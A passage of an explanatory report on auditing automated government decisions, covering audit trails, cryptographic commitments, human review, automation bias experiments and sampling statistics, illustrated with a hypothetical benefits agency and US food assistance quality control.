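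American securities markets already keep far larger records than a benefits agency would need. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close and regained much of the loss within half an hour. Regulators had to piece together records from many separate exchanges and firms, and published their reconstruction on 30 September, nearly five months later.

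As Securities Lawyer 101 recounts, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded by requiring a single record of trading, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a plan for the system in 2016. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the system covers every order in listed securities and records when each is created, routed, changed, cancelled or executed. It links the identifiers that brokers and exchanges give an order, so a regulator can follow the order from one firm to the next. When a broker sends an order to an exchange, both must report it, so if one fails to, the other's report has no match.

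The CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026). Its cloud computing bill that year was $135 million, or about 88 cents per million events. If the benefits agency recorded 100 events for each of its ten million decisions a year, the resulting billion events would cost about $880 at that rate. Each event would cost more in a small system, and claimants' documents take up more space than stock orders, but the price of storage is still unlikely to stop an agency from keeping detailed logs.

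The total cost of the CAT has still caused years of dispute. In 2016, the SEC estimated that running the central database would cost $55.8 million a year. The operators first budgeted $249 million for 2025, then cut that to $188 million. FTF News' *SEC Implements Cost Savings Plan for CAT System* puts the 2026 budget at about $156 million. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains that a federal appeals court struck down the funding arrangement in July 2025, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers.

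Privacy has also caused conflict, because the CAT could connect trades to named people. SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, says in *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* that it has raised privacy and data risks for many years. In January 2026, the SEC ended the collection of customers' names, addresses and dates of birth and ordered those already in the system to be deleted. A benefits agency could keep only case numbers in its action log and store names in a separate database with tighter access. It could not delete the names, because it may have to find people and pay them back.

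In March 2026, the SEC approved further cuts. RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) lists the deletion of data older than three years, looser processing deadlines and a spending cap, with estimated savings of $50 million to $70 million a year. The SEC believes the system keeps its core functions. A critic of an earlier round of cuts predicted "death by a thousand cuts"; FTF News identifies the critic as Schiffrin.

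Three years would be too short a time for a benefits agency to keep its records. Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015, and the court did not approve the first settlement until 2021. An agency that deleted records after three years would, by 2021, have lost those of the earliest debts, including the information it needed to repay people.

On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal the rule that created the CAT and run the system itself. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), Congress would pay for it, and exchanges and brokers would report directly to the SEC. The public can comment until 25 January 2027. The proposal would also require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. A benefits agency also needs accurate clocks, though they can be less precise. If the authorisation server's clock runs three minutes fast,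 it logs a 10:02 approval as 10:05. A lawful payment made at 10:04 then appears to come before its approval and looks like a violation.

### The European logging duty

Under Article 12 of its AI Act, the European Union is requiring high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, so a language model that judged good cause for the heating supplement would probably be covered. A fixed program that only applies rules written by people probably would not count as an AI system under the Act.

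Zhao reports that a July 2026 amendment set new dates for these duties. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by other European safety laws.

Article 12 does not specify which records are needed to answer a particular question or who should write them. An agency could therefore comply with it and still be unable to show that approval came before payment. Standards bodies are working on the details, but neither the international standard on AI logging nor its European counterpart was final in September 2026. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format with required fields for the agent's identity, the action and the outcome. The format links entries in a hash chain but makes signatures optional. A shared format would make logs easier to compare, but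 the logs would still not include events that nobody recorded.

Non-binding guidance for American agencies addresses similar issues. *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) makes an accessible audit trail one of four principles for state and local governments that build AI agents.

### Proving that a secret rule was applied

Agencies have good reasons to keep some rules secret. If the benefits agency published the scoring rule it uses to pick claims for a fraud investigation, people who commit fraud would learn how to avoid being picked. But if the rule is secret, claimants might suspect the agency of using a harsher rule for some of them, or of changing the rule after a complaint. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) proposes using two methods from cryptography to address these suspicions.

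A *commitment* fixes the rule without revealing it. When the director signs the scoring rule, the agency adds a long random number to the text, computes the fingerprint of the result and publishes only the fingerprint. Without the random number, outsiders could guess likely versions of the rule and check whether their fingerprints matched. If a court later demands the rule, the agency hands over the text and the number. The court recomputes the fingerprint, and a match shows that this is the rule the agency committed to.

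A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the agency show that it used the committed rule in a particular case while still keeping the rule secret. The statement it proves might be: "The rule behind the published fingerprint gives this claimant's file a score of 71." One family of methods works roughly like this:

1. Software breaks the calculation into a long list of simple equations.
2. The agency encodes the values in those equations so that one false step would cause errors in many places. It adds random values to hide the real ones and commits to the whole encoding.
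3. A checker picks a few places at random, and the agency reveals only those.
4. The checker tests whether the revealed values are consistent with the equations.

If a false calculation caused errors in at least half of the places that could be checked, the chance of 40 random checks all missing them would be at most 1 in 2^40, or about one in a trillion. In practice, a hash usually replaces the checker's random choices, so the agency can produce the proof once and anyone can verify it later.

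Because every claimant's proof refers to the same fingerprint, the agency cannot secretly use a different rule for one of them. But the proofs would still be valid if the rule were unlawful or treated groups differently. They would have been valid for every Robodebt demand. A judge or an independent auditor would still have to read the secret rule in private.

A proof does not establish that the facts are correct either. If the claimant had a right to see the data in her file, she could catch a wrong income figure even without seeing the rule.

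These methods suit a fixed scoring program much better than a large language model. A language model performs billions of multiplications for each word it writes, and proving that it did them all correctly takes far more computing than making the decision. The agency could still commit to the exact model version and to each input. An auditor with access could then rerun a disputed case and know that nobody had swapped either one.

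## Human review of individual decisions

Many laws rely on officials' approval to protect people from a machine's mistakes. Whether this protects them depends on what the official can find out before approving a decision and what she can do if she finds a mistake. A record can prove that she approved a payment at 10:02, but not that she opened the file first.

A system might propose to refuse a claimant because her file contains a stranger's income of 2,150. To stop the refusal, a reviewer needs access to the tax record and time to open it, because the system's summary shows only "income 2,150, limit 2,000". The reviewer has to know enough about the tax data to notice that the date of birth is wrong. She also needs the authority to change the outcome, and she must not suffer for using it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) similarly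 argues that an effective reviewer has real power over the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions (including the ability to stay attentive) and the right intentions.

The reviewer can do all of this with ten minutes per file. If the agency's volume grows fivefold and its staff does not, she has two minutes. She will probably stop opening the tax record and rely on the summary, which is quicker to read but repeats the wrong figure. If the agency has also added new schemes, she will see files under rules she hardly knows. She also gets less practice at working out claims herself because the system now does it.

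The reviewer may have formal authority to change a decision but no practical way to do it. An "override" button is no use if it returns the file to the system, which reads the same tax record and refuses again. Sterz and colleagues call choices like this "pseudo-options".

A reviewer's workload can discourage her from disagreeing with the system even if nobody disciplines her for it. At two minutes a file, she is expected to review 225 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. If a correction takes 20 minutes, because she has to ring the tax office and write a justification, it uses up the time for ten other files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

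### Fast approvals at a court and an insurer

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases. In a typical request, a company that has bought old debts asks to win because the person it sued never replied. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) estimates that court staff spend an average of four minutes on each case. They must check each file, which averages about 55 pages, against more than a dozen legal requirements. Law students trained by the researchers to check the files against written guidelines took 14 minutes.

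The researchers drew a random sample of 92 requests, and the court had granted all of them. Six had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over or missing evidence of who owned it. Four minutes may be too short to catch such defects. Trust in computers can't explain the errors, because no machine had proposed these outcomes.

If a system is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of its proposals, so a high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. But the rate does limit how many errors they can have caught. If 1% of proposals are wrong and reviewers approve 99.9%, they have stopped at most a tenth of the wrong ones. The Los Angeles court approved 100% of the sample, so any errors in it got through.

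A lawsuit against Cigna, an American health insurer, alleges that doctors approved rejections by its PxDx algorithm much faster. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), the suit alleges that each rejection took 1.2 seconds on average, and that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month. Even if the director had done nothing else in a 160-hour working month, that would have left less than ten seconds per claim. The claimants' lawyers and the news organisation ProPublica concluded that doctors must have confirmed the algorithm's decisions in bulk, although the law required them to review claims individually.

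No court has decided whether these allegations are true. At the end of March 2025, a federal judge dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) adds that he let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty proceed because Cigna's own rules required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care.

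The lawsuit against Cigna continued after the "order of dismissal" of 13 August 2026 listed in Georgetown Law's *Kisting Leung et al v Cigna Corporation et al*. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed the day before the order, the parties had agreed to drop one plaintiff's claims and keep those of the other two. On 24 August, the two remaining plaintiffs and Cigna filed another *Joint Stipulation* (2026) asking for more time. They were still gathering evidence and had not finished arguing over whether the case could proceed as a class action.

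### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and discount evidence against it. A review article, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each image had a suggested rating beside it, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

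*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to work in a benefits agency. The researchers tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, with an average of four years' experience, on 45 difficult questions about eligibility for food stamps. A control group of 31 answered alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance so they could vary the share of correct ones from 53% to 100%.

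Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% of the questions right, and those with the most accurate chatbots got 76%. But on easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 75% to about 30%, so many caseworkers gave up an answer they would have got right alone. They also ignored good advice, getting only 65% of hard questions right even with a perfect chatbot. How accurate they thought their chatbot was had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04). Caseworkers with chatbots took about as long per question as those without.

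Training does not remove automation bias. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician reports that doctors whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those whose suggestions were error-free.

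A warning at the right moment may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such a warning on 72 doctors. Half of ChatGPT's recommendations contained serious errors. One group also saw a figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, which combined the ratings of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

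Automation bias may be weaker than some studies suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result, or experts doing an unfamiliar task. In studies where experts did their normal work, the bias was much weaker or absent. Gosciak's caseworkers fall between these groups, since they said only about half the questions resembled their daily work. The agency's reviewers may therefore reject a wrong suggestion about the heating supplement, which they know well, but accept one about a scheme added to the system last month.

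### When review adds errors

Reviewers also overturn decisions that were right. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) accordingly counts oversight as effective only if it reduces harm, including any harm that the reviewers themselves cause. If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of its wrong decisions that reviewers correct and *f* the share of its right decisions that they spoil, then review reduces the total number of errors only if

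*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose 1% of the agency's ten million decisions are wrong, and it pays more than a thousand reviewers to check every decision. If they correct half of the 100,000 wrong decisions, 50,000 remain. If they also wrongly overturn 1% of the 9.9 million right ones, they add 99,000 new errors, and the total rises from 100,000 to 149,000. These reviewers would reduce the number of errors only if they wrongly overturned fewer than about one right decision in 200, and with a more accurate system that limit would be even lower.

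Experiments that compare people, AI and the two together suggest that this happens often. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison between very different tasks. But in the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The experiments varied widely and included creative work as well as decisions, so these averages do not predict what would happen at any particular agency.

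The effect of combining people with AI depends heavily on which is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives figures from the same researchers' 2024 analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

An agency would normally automate a decision that the system makes at least as well as its staff. In the usual arrangement, a reviewer then reads the same file and judges the same question, which will tend to make the decisions worse. The reviewer may still be better at some parts of the job, such as ringing the claimant to ask whether she really earned 2,150 last month. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided a task between them, though their data cannot show that the division caused the improvement.

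### Green's case against human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that people cannot provide the oversight of algorithms that governments rely on as a safeguard. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress an official's discretion to depart from the machine's advice, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

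An agency can avoid a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having somebody click "accept". Letting officials override the system helps only if they do so in the right cases, and Green cites evidence that they generally choose badly. American judges, for instance, often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

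"Meaningful" human involvement usually requires that reviewers can disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. But permission to disagree doesn't help if reviewers judge badly when to use it. Studies found that explanations can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, also persists after people are trained and explicitly told to check the output.

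The evidence on explanations has become more mixed since then. Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI improved people's performance more when it gave an explanation. This does not show that explanations help people catch the AI's errors, because people who defer to a mostly accurate system will improve on average while still accepting its mistakes.

Green's second objection is that human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. An agency can justify adopting an algorithm that it would not trust to act alone by saying that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame that person. For example, Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although by his own account the software was wrong 96% of the time, and the investigators had not chosen to buy it.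 Green thinks officials should improve or stop using any algorithm that they would trust only with frequent human corrections.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. An agency does not meet this requirement by naming a responsible manager who neither understood the behaviour nor could influence it.

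Green would replace these policies with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why it suits this kind of decision and provide evidence that the proposed human review works. The public could then examine the case, and the agency could not start using the algorithm until it had approval through a democratic process.

The benefits agency could gather that evidence by having its reviewers check 1,000 old files with known answers, 100 of them wrongly decided, under the time limits and targets they would face in practice. The results would give it *c* and *f*. If the reviewers corrected 20 of the 100 wrong decisions but wrongly overturned 45 of the 900 right ones, the number of wrong decisions would rise from 100 to 125, and the agency could not present their work as a safeguard.

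### What better conditions can achieve

The best reply to Green is that people fail at review because agencies make the job impossible, and that they do much better with enough time and something they can check. Worledge and colleagues best support this. They built an assistant for the Los Angeles debt cases that recommends whether a file meets each legal requirement and quotes the passage that supports its answer. They then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each of them 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Half the students had the assistant.

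Students with the assistant judged the requirements 5.3 percentage points more accurately than students without it, and took 26% less time. They rejected 82% of the cases that should never have led to a judgment, compared with 73% for the other students, and accepted more of the valid ones. The rejection rates are based on only 11 reviews of such cases in each group. The assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some. On most requirements they did slightly better than either the assistant or the students alone, although the difference from the assistant could be due to chance.

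Human review can work in some conditions. Even the students without the assistant did far better than the court, which had rejected none of the six seriously defective requests in the sample. The students had a checklist and more than twice as much time. Green himself mentions a child welfare office near Pittsburgh whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

But meeting those conditions would take more reviewers than the benefits agency is likely to have. Even with a 26% saving in time, it would need about 750 reviewers instead of 1,010, and it is likely to have only 50. The assistant also worked best where a reviewer could confirm an answer, such as the date of the last payment, by looking at one passage, and no passage can settle whether a cancelled flight is "good cause".

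The reply also does not address Green's second objection, that even reliable reviewers would draw blame away from the people who chose the system. A careful reviewer who checked a Robodebt demand against its formula would have approved an unlawful debt. The Los Angeles experiment is the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce before they rely on human review. It is a reason to demand such trials, since how well human review works seems to vary by task.

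### What the law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, including for decisions that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Read literally, the word "solely" leaves a large gap. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025) point out in *The Inscrutable Code?* that minimal human involvement can take a decision outside such a definition, even if the person involved has no realistic chance of affecting the outcome. European regulators have tried to close the gap through guidance. As Green recounts, they want oversight to be more than a "token gesture" and to be carried out by someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to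 change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If officials at the benefits agency almost always followed a fraud score, the score could count as the decision even if an official signed the letter. The court did not say how often officials would have to depart from the score for it not to count as the decision.

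Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The act also allows solely automated decisions in more situations than before, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. People affected can still ask for a human to intervene.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For public benefits, these duties apply from December 2027, as does the logging duty. They cover most of what a reviewer needs, but they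 set no minimum time per case.

According to Green, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires human intervention points in federal decisions with a "high" or "very high" impact, and a human must make the final decision. This requirement does not specify how carefully that person must review the case.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on AI for federal agencies. Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision-Making*, see American policy that year as part of a wider loosening of AI rules that also includes the EU and China. The guidance still requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, train the staff who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. The testing resembles the first stage of Green's proposal, but the guidance does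 not require public approval.

None of these rules requires an agency to show that its reviewers catch any particular share of errors. CDT's *Humans in the Loop* (2025), a guide to good practice from an American civil liberties group, notes that there is little research or guidance on what human oversight should look like in practice.

### Choosing which decisions people see

An agency that cannot review every decision properly can use *triage*, which means reviewing some decisions carefully and leaving the rest to the system. The choice usually depends on the stakes, whether a mistake can be undone and how uncertain the system is. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends putting a person in the loop for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people, while staff monitor the rest. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot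 at all for the questions that matter most to a client, such as eligibility.

With 50 reviewers, the benefits agency can carry out 495,000 ten-minute reviews a year. It might use them like this:

| Decisions that go to a person | Reason | Cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a benefit that is someone's main income | Hard to undo | 150,000 |
| Demanding repayment of more than 1,000 | High stakes | 100,000 |
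| Good-cause cases in which repeated runs of the model disagree | Uncertain | 60,000 |

These 310,000 cases would occupy about 31 reviewers and leave 19 for appeals and random checks. The agency can repay a heating supplement that it wrongly refused, but a tenant who loses her flat after her benefit stops will not get the flat back when the money arrives. The triage rules are also policy. Raising the repayment limit from 1,000 to 1,500 may deprive thousands of people of a review, so the director should approve the limit as she would any other rule.

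Uncertainty is the hardest of the three to measure. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called *conformal prediction*, in which the system proposes a set of possible answers instead of one. The agency first runs the system on past cases with known answers to find how large the sets must be to contain the right answer at least, for example, 95% of the time. If the set for a new case contains one answer, the system decides, and if it contains several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, people choosing from such a set were more accurate than people choosing from every possible answer.

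The guarantee holds only on average, and only while new cases resemble the old ones. In 300,000 good-cause cases, a 95% guarantee allows up to 15,000 sets that lack the right answer. Because the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", a set that lacks the right one can contain only the wrong one. The agency can't distinguish such a set from a correct single answer, so no person reviews the case.

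A fixed program has the same weakness in a more extreme form, because it gives no sign of uncertainty about any case. Robodebt calculated an exact figure for each debt, and nothing in the arithmetic would have marked a case as doubtful.

Triage can also mislead managers about how often the system is wrong. If reviewers see only flagged files, their corrections don't measure the error rate in the other 9.69 million decisions. The claimant with the stranger's income would be among those, because she stands to lose 60 a month, the agency can repay her later, and the program's finding that 2,150 is more than 2,000 is not in doubt. Nobody will open her file unless she complains or the agency also picks some files at random.

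## Auditing by random sample

An agency can estimate how many of its decisions are wrong by reviewing a small random sample of them, which is called a *sampling audit*. If the benefits agency's error rate were 5%, half a million of its ten million decisions a year would be wrong. The agency could estimate that rate to within one percentage point by reviewing about 1,825 decisions, which would take one person a little over two months.

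The auditor has to pick files after the system has decided them, using a method that staff cannot predict or influence. Otherwise staff could take more care over the files they expect her to open.

### How precision depends on the size of the sample

Let *p* be the true share of wrong decisions, and score each reviewed decision 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average score in the sample is the estimate of *p*. How far this estimate tends to stray from *p* depends on the variance of a single score, which is its average squared distance from *p*. A wrong decision turns up with probability *p*, and its score lies 1 − *p* away. A right decision turns up with probability 1 − *p*, and its score lies *p* away. So

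variance of one score = *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The variances of *n* independent scores add up to *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the total score by *n* to get the average divides the variance by *n*², which leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root of this is the *standard error*. In large samples, the estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the truth about 95% of the time, so the margin *m* at 95% confidence is

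*m* = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

and the sample needed for a given margin is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

For a rate of 5% and a margin of one point, this gives 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0001, or about 1,825.

The total number of decisions does not appear in the formula. A file picked at random has a 5% chance of being wrong whether it comes from a list of 100,000 or of ten million. The formula assumes the auditor could pick the same file twice. If she cannot, the margin is multiplied by √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)), where *N* is the total. This correction cuts the sample for 100,000 decisions from 1,825 to 1,793 and makes no practical difference for ten million. Unlike case review, a sampling audit therefore takes hardly any more work as the agency's volume grows.

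Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. A low error rate also requires a narrower margin, because if only 1% of decisions are wrong, a margin of one point is as large as the rate itself. Estimating that rate to within 0.2 points takes 9,508 cases, about a year's work for one reviewer.

An estimate applies only to the system that made the sampled decisions. If the agency installs a new version of its language model every month, a sample from March is weak evidence about decisions made in April. An estimate to within one percentage point for each version would take 21,900 reviews a year.

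### Small groups and rare faults

A low overall error rate can hide a high rate in one region. Suppose the agency has 50 regions of equal size. One could get 30% of its decisions wrong while the others average 4.5%, and the overall rate would still be about 5%. A national sample of 1,825 contains only about 36 cases from each region, which gives a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points for a region with a 5% error rate. To get a margin of one point in every region, the agency has to review 1,825 cases from each.

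| What the agency wants to know | Cases to review | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| The overall rate, to within 1 point | 1,825 | 0.2 |
| The overall rate, to within 0.5 points | 7,300 | 0.7 |
| The rate in each of 50 regions, to within 1 point | 91,250 | 9 |
| The rate for each of four benefits in each region, to within 1 point | 365,000 | 37 |
| Whether a fault that affects 1 case in 100,000 exists (95% chance of seeing it) | 300,000 | 30 |

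If 31 of the agency's 50 reviewers handle the high-stakes and uncertain cases, the other 19 could do the regional audit and some appeals, but not the work in the last two rows. Labels from a machine reviewer may reduce the number of cases people have to read.

A sample with no errors doesn't prove that every decision was correct. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random cases are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 3,000 cases and an error rate of 0.1%, that is about 5%. An auditor who finds 3,000 correct decisions in a row can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is no higher than about 0.1%. In ten million decisions, that still allows for 10,000 wrong ones. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate this upper limit as roughly 3/*n*.

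The same formula gives the last row of the table. Suppose a fault in the link to the tax office assigns another person's income to one claimant in 100,000. It harms 100 people a year, and a sample of 1,825 has less than a 2% chance of including any of them. Reviewers would need to check about 300,000 cases to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Even then, they would find three of these errors on average and might record each as an isolated slip.

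### Stratified, risk-weighted and sequential samples

An auditor can often learn more from the same number of reviews by using a *stratified* sample, which means dividing the decisions into groups and drawing a separate random sample from each. The 300,000 good-cause cases are 3% of the agency's decisions, so a simple random sample of 1,825 would contain about 55 of them. The auditor could instead draw 900 from this group and 925 from the rest.

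Suppose 108 of the 900 good-cause decisions are wrong, and nine of the 925 others. To estimate the overall error rate, the auditor must weight each group by its share of all decisions. Good-cause decisions make up 3% of the total and have a 12% error rate, while the other 97% have an error rate of about 1%, so the overall rate is about 1.3%. Simply adding up the errors gives 117 out of 1,825, or 6.4%, which is about five times too high. Stratifying helps only with groups the auditor thought of. If the system treats people with foreign qualifications badly and they aren't sampled as a separate group, the errors in their cases won't be visible in the averages.

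*Risk-weighted* sampling gives a higher chance of selection to cases where an error is more likely or would do more harm. The agency might review 6,000 of its 300,000 riskiest decisions (one in 50) and 970 of the other 9.7 million (one in 10,000). Each error found among the 970 represents an estimated 10,000 errors, so the estimate for this group is zero if reviewers find none, 10,000 if they find one and 20,000 if they find two. Risk scores usually come from past errors, so the sample favours the kinds of mistake the agency already knows about.

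Choosing which cases to audit by their outcome can change how officials decide. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) describes the "Bellmon Review" of the early 1980s, in which the US Social Security Administration reviewed the decisions of judges who were especially inclined to grant disability benefits. A judge could avoid this scrutiny by refusing more claims. Lawsuits and political opposition ended the programme. Ho and colleagues also warn that officials may take less care over cases they think nobody will sample.

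*Sequential* sampling means reviewing cases in batches and stopping once the answer is clear. If 40 of the first 200 decisions are wrong, the auditor hardly needs to review another 1,625 to tell the director that the error rate is above 5%. But each time she checks the results, she risks being misled by chance. If the true rate is exactly 5% and she runs the usual 95% test after each of ten equal batches, she has about a 19% chance of concluding at some point that the rate is not 5%, instead of the 5% she intended. An agency that wants good news could keep sampling until a lucky batch takes the estimate below its target, then stop. To prevent this, the auditor has to fix the stopping rule in advance and set a stricter standard for stopping early.

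### What counts as an error

All these formulas assume that a reviewer can tell a wrong decision from a right one. Suppose 1% of decisions are wrong, and reviewers recognise half of the wrong ones but also object to 1% of the right ones. They will report an error rate of 0.5% + 0.99%, or about 1.5%. A larger sample would only bring the estimate closer to 1.5%, because it reduces the variation from random sampling but not the reviewers' mistakes, which the margin of error doesn't include.

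It is often unclear whether a decision was a mistake. Ho and colleagues cite two disability judges in the same Social Security office who drew their cases from the same population. One granted 89% of claims and the other 19%. If these two reviewed the agency's good-cause decisions, the error rates they reported would depend more on their own standards than on the system's accuracy. An agency can measure this disagreement by having two reviewers judge the same files independently. If they disagree on 10% of the files, a reported error rate of 5% depends heavily on who reviewed them.

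Reviewers also need a standard for what counts as an error. They can count a decision as wrong whenever they would have decided differently, or only when no reasonable official could have reached it. The second standard is more lenient and can produce a much lower error rate from the same files. Ho and colleagues recommend that agencies publish their standard and keep it the same, because pressure to report better figures can lead reviewers to relax it without any formal change.

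A clearer definition of a good decision helps. Staff at Social Security's internal appeals body used to write up cases in many different formats. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022), the body then defined a good decision as one that is factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record and compliant with policy. It also turned the disability rules into a decision tree with about 2,000 possible types of decision. Staff could use the resulting data to see which rules caused the most errors in which offices. They traced nearly all the errors to shortcuts that usually gave the right answer, and rewrote unclear guidance.

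### Quality control of US food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), once known as food stamps, helps poor American households buy food. The federal government has paid for the benefits, while the states decide who receives them and how much each household gets. Each state must audit a random sample of its own decisions.

The state draws one sample from households that receive benefits and another from its decisions to refuse, suspend or end them. eCFR's *§ 275.11 Sampling* requires a state with 60,000 or more households on its monthly books to review at least 2,400 of them a year, or 1,020 if it promises not to use the sample size to challenge the resulting error rate. Both minimums stop rising at 60,000 households, so the largest states need no more reviews than medium-sized ones. For the sample of decisions, the minimum levels off at 800, or 680 with a similar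 promise. The government recommends taking every *k*th case on the list after a random start. A state may not swap a difficult case for an easier one.

These reviews are much more thorough than a ten-minute look at a file. Under the rules reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 275.10*, the reviewer reads the case record, interviews a household member, contacts outside sources and consults income databases. She then works out what the household should have received and compares it with what the state authorised.

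States have an interest in finding few errors, so federal staff repeat some of the reviews. eCFR's *§ 275.3 Federal monitoring* sets a target of 400 households in each larger state. If the state and federal reviewers disagree about a case, the state can ask for an arbitrator who took no part in the federal check. The states review about 50,000 cases a year and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) repeats about half of them, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Quality Control*. Statisticians then combine the two sets of findings by regression, which roughly means that they measure how far federal findings differ from the state's in the repeated cases and adjust the state's figure accordingly.

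The *payment error rate* is based on dollars rather than cases. It adds overpayments and underpayments together, excluding errors that don't exceed a set threshold. If two households are each due $800 and one gets $880 while the other gets $720, the total paid is correct, but the error rate is 10%. Most errors are unintentional, so the rate does not measure fraud.

In June 2026, USDA (2026) put the national SNAP payment error rate for the year to September 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion. CBPP's *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families and State* reports that overpayments made up 9.28 percentage points and underpayments 1.33. State rates ranged from 2.47% in South Dakota to 23.15% in Alaska.

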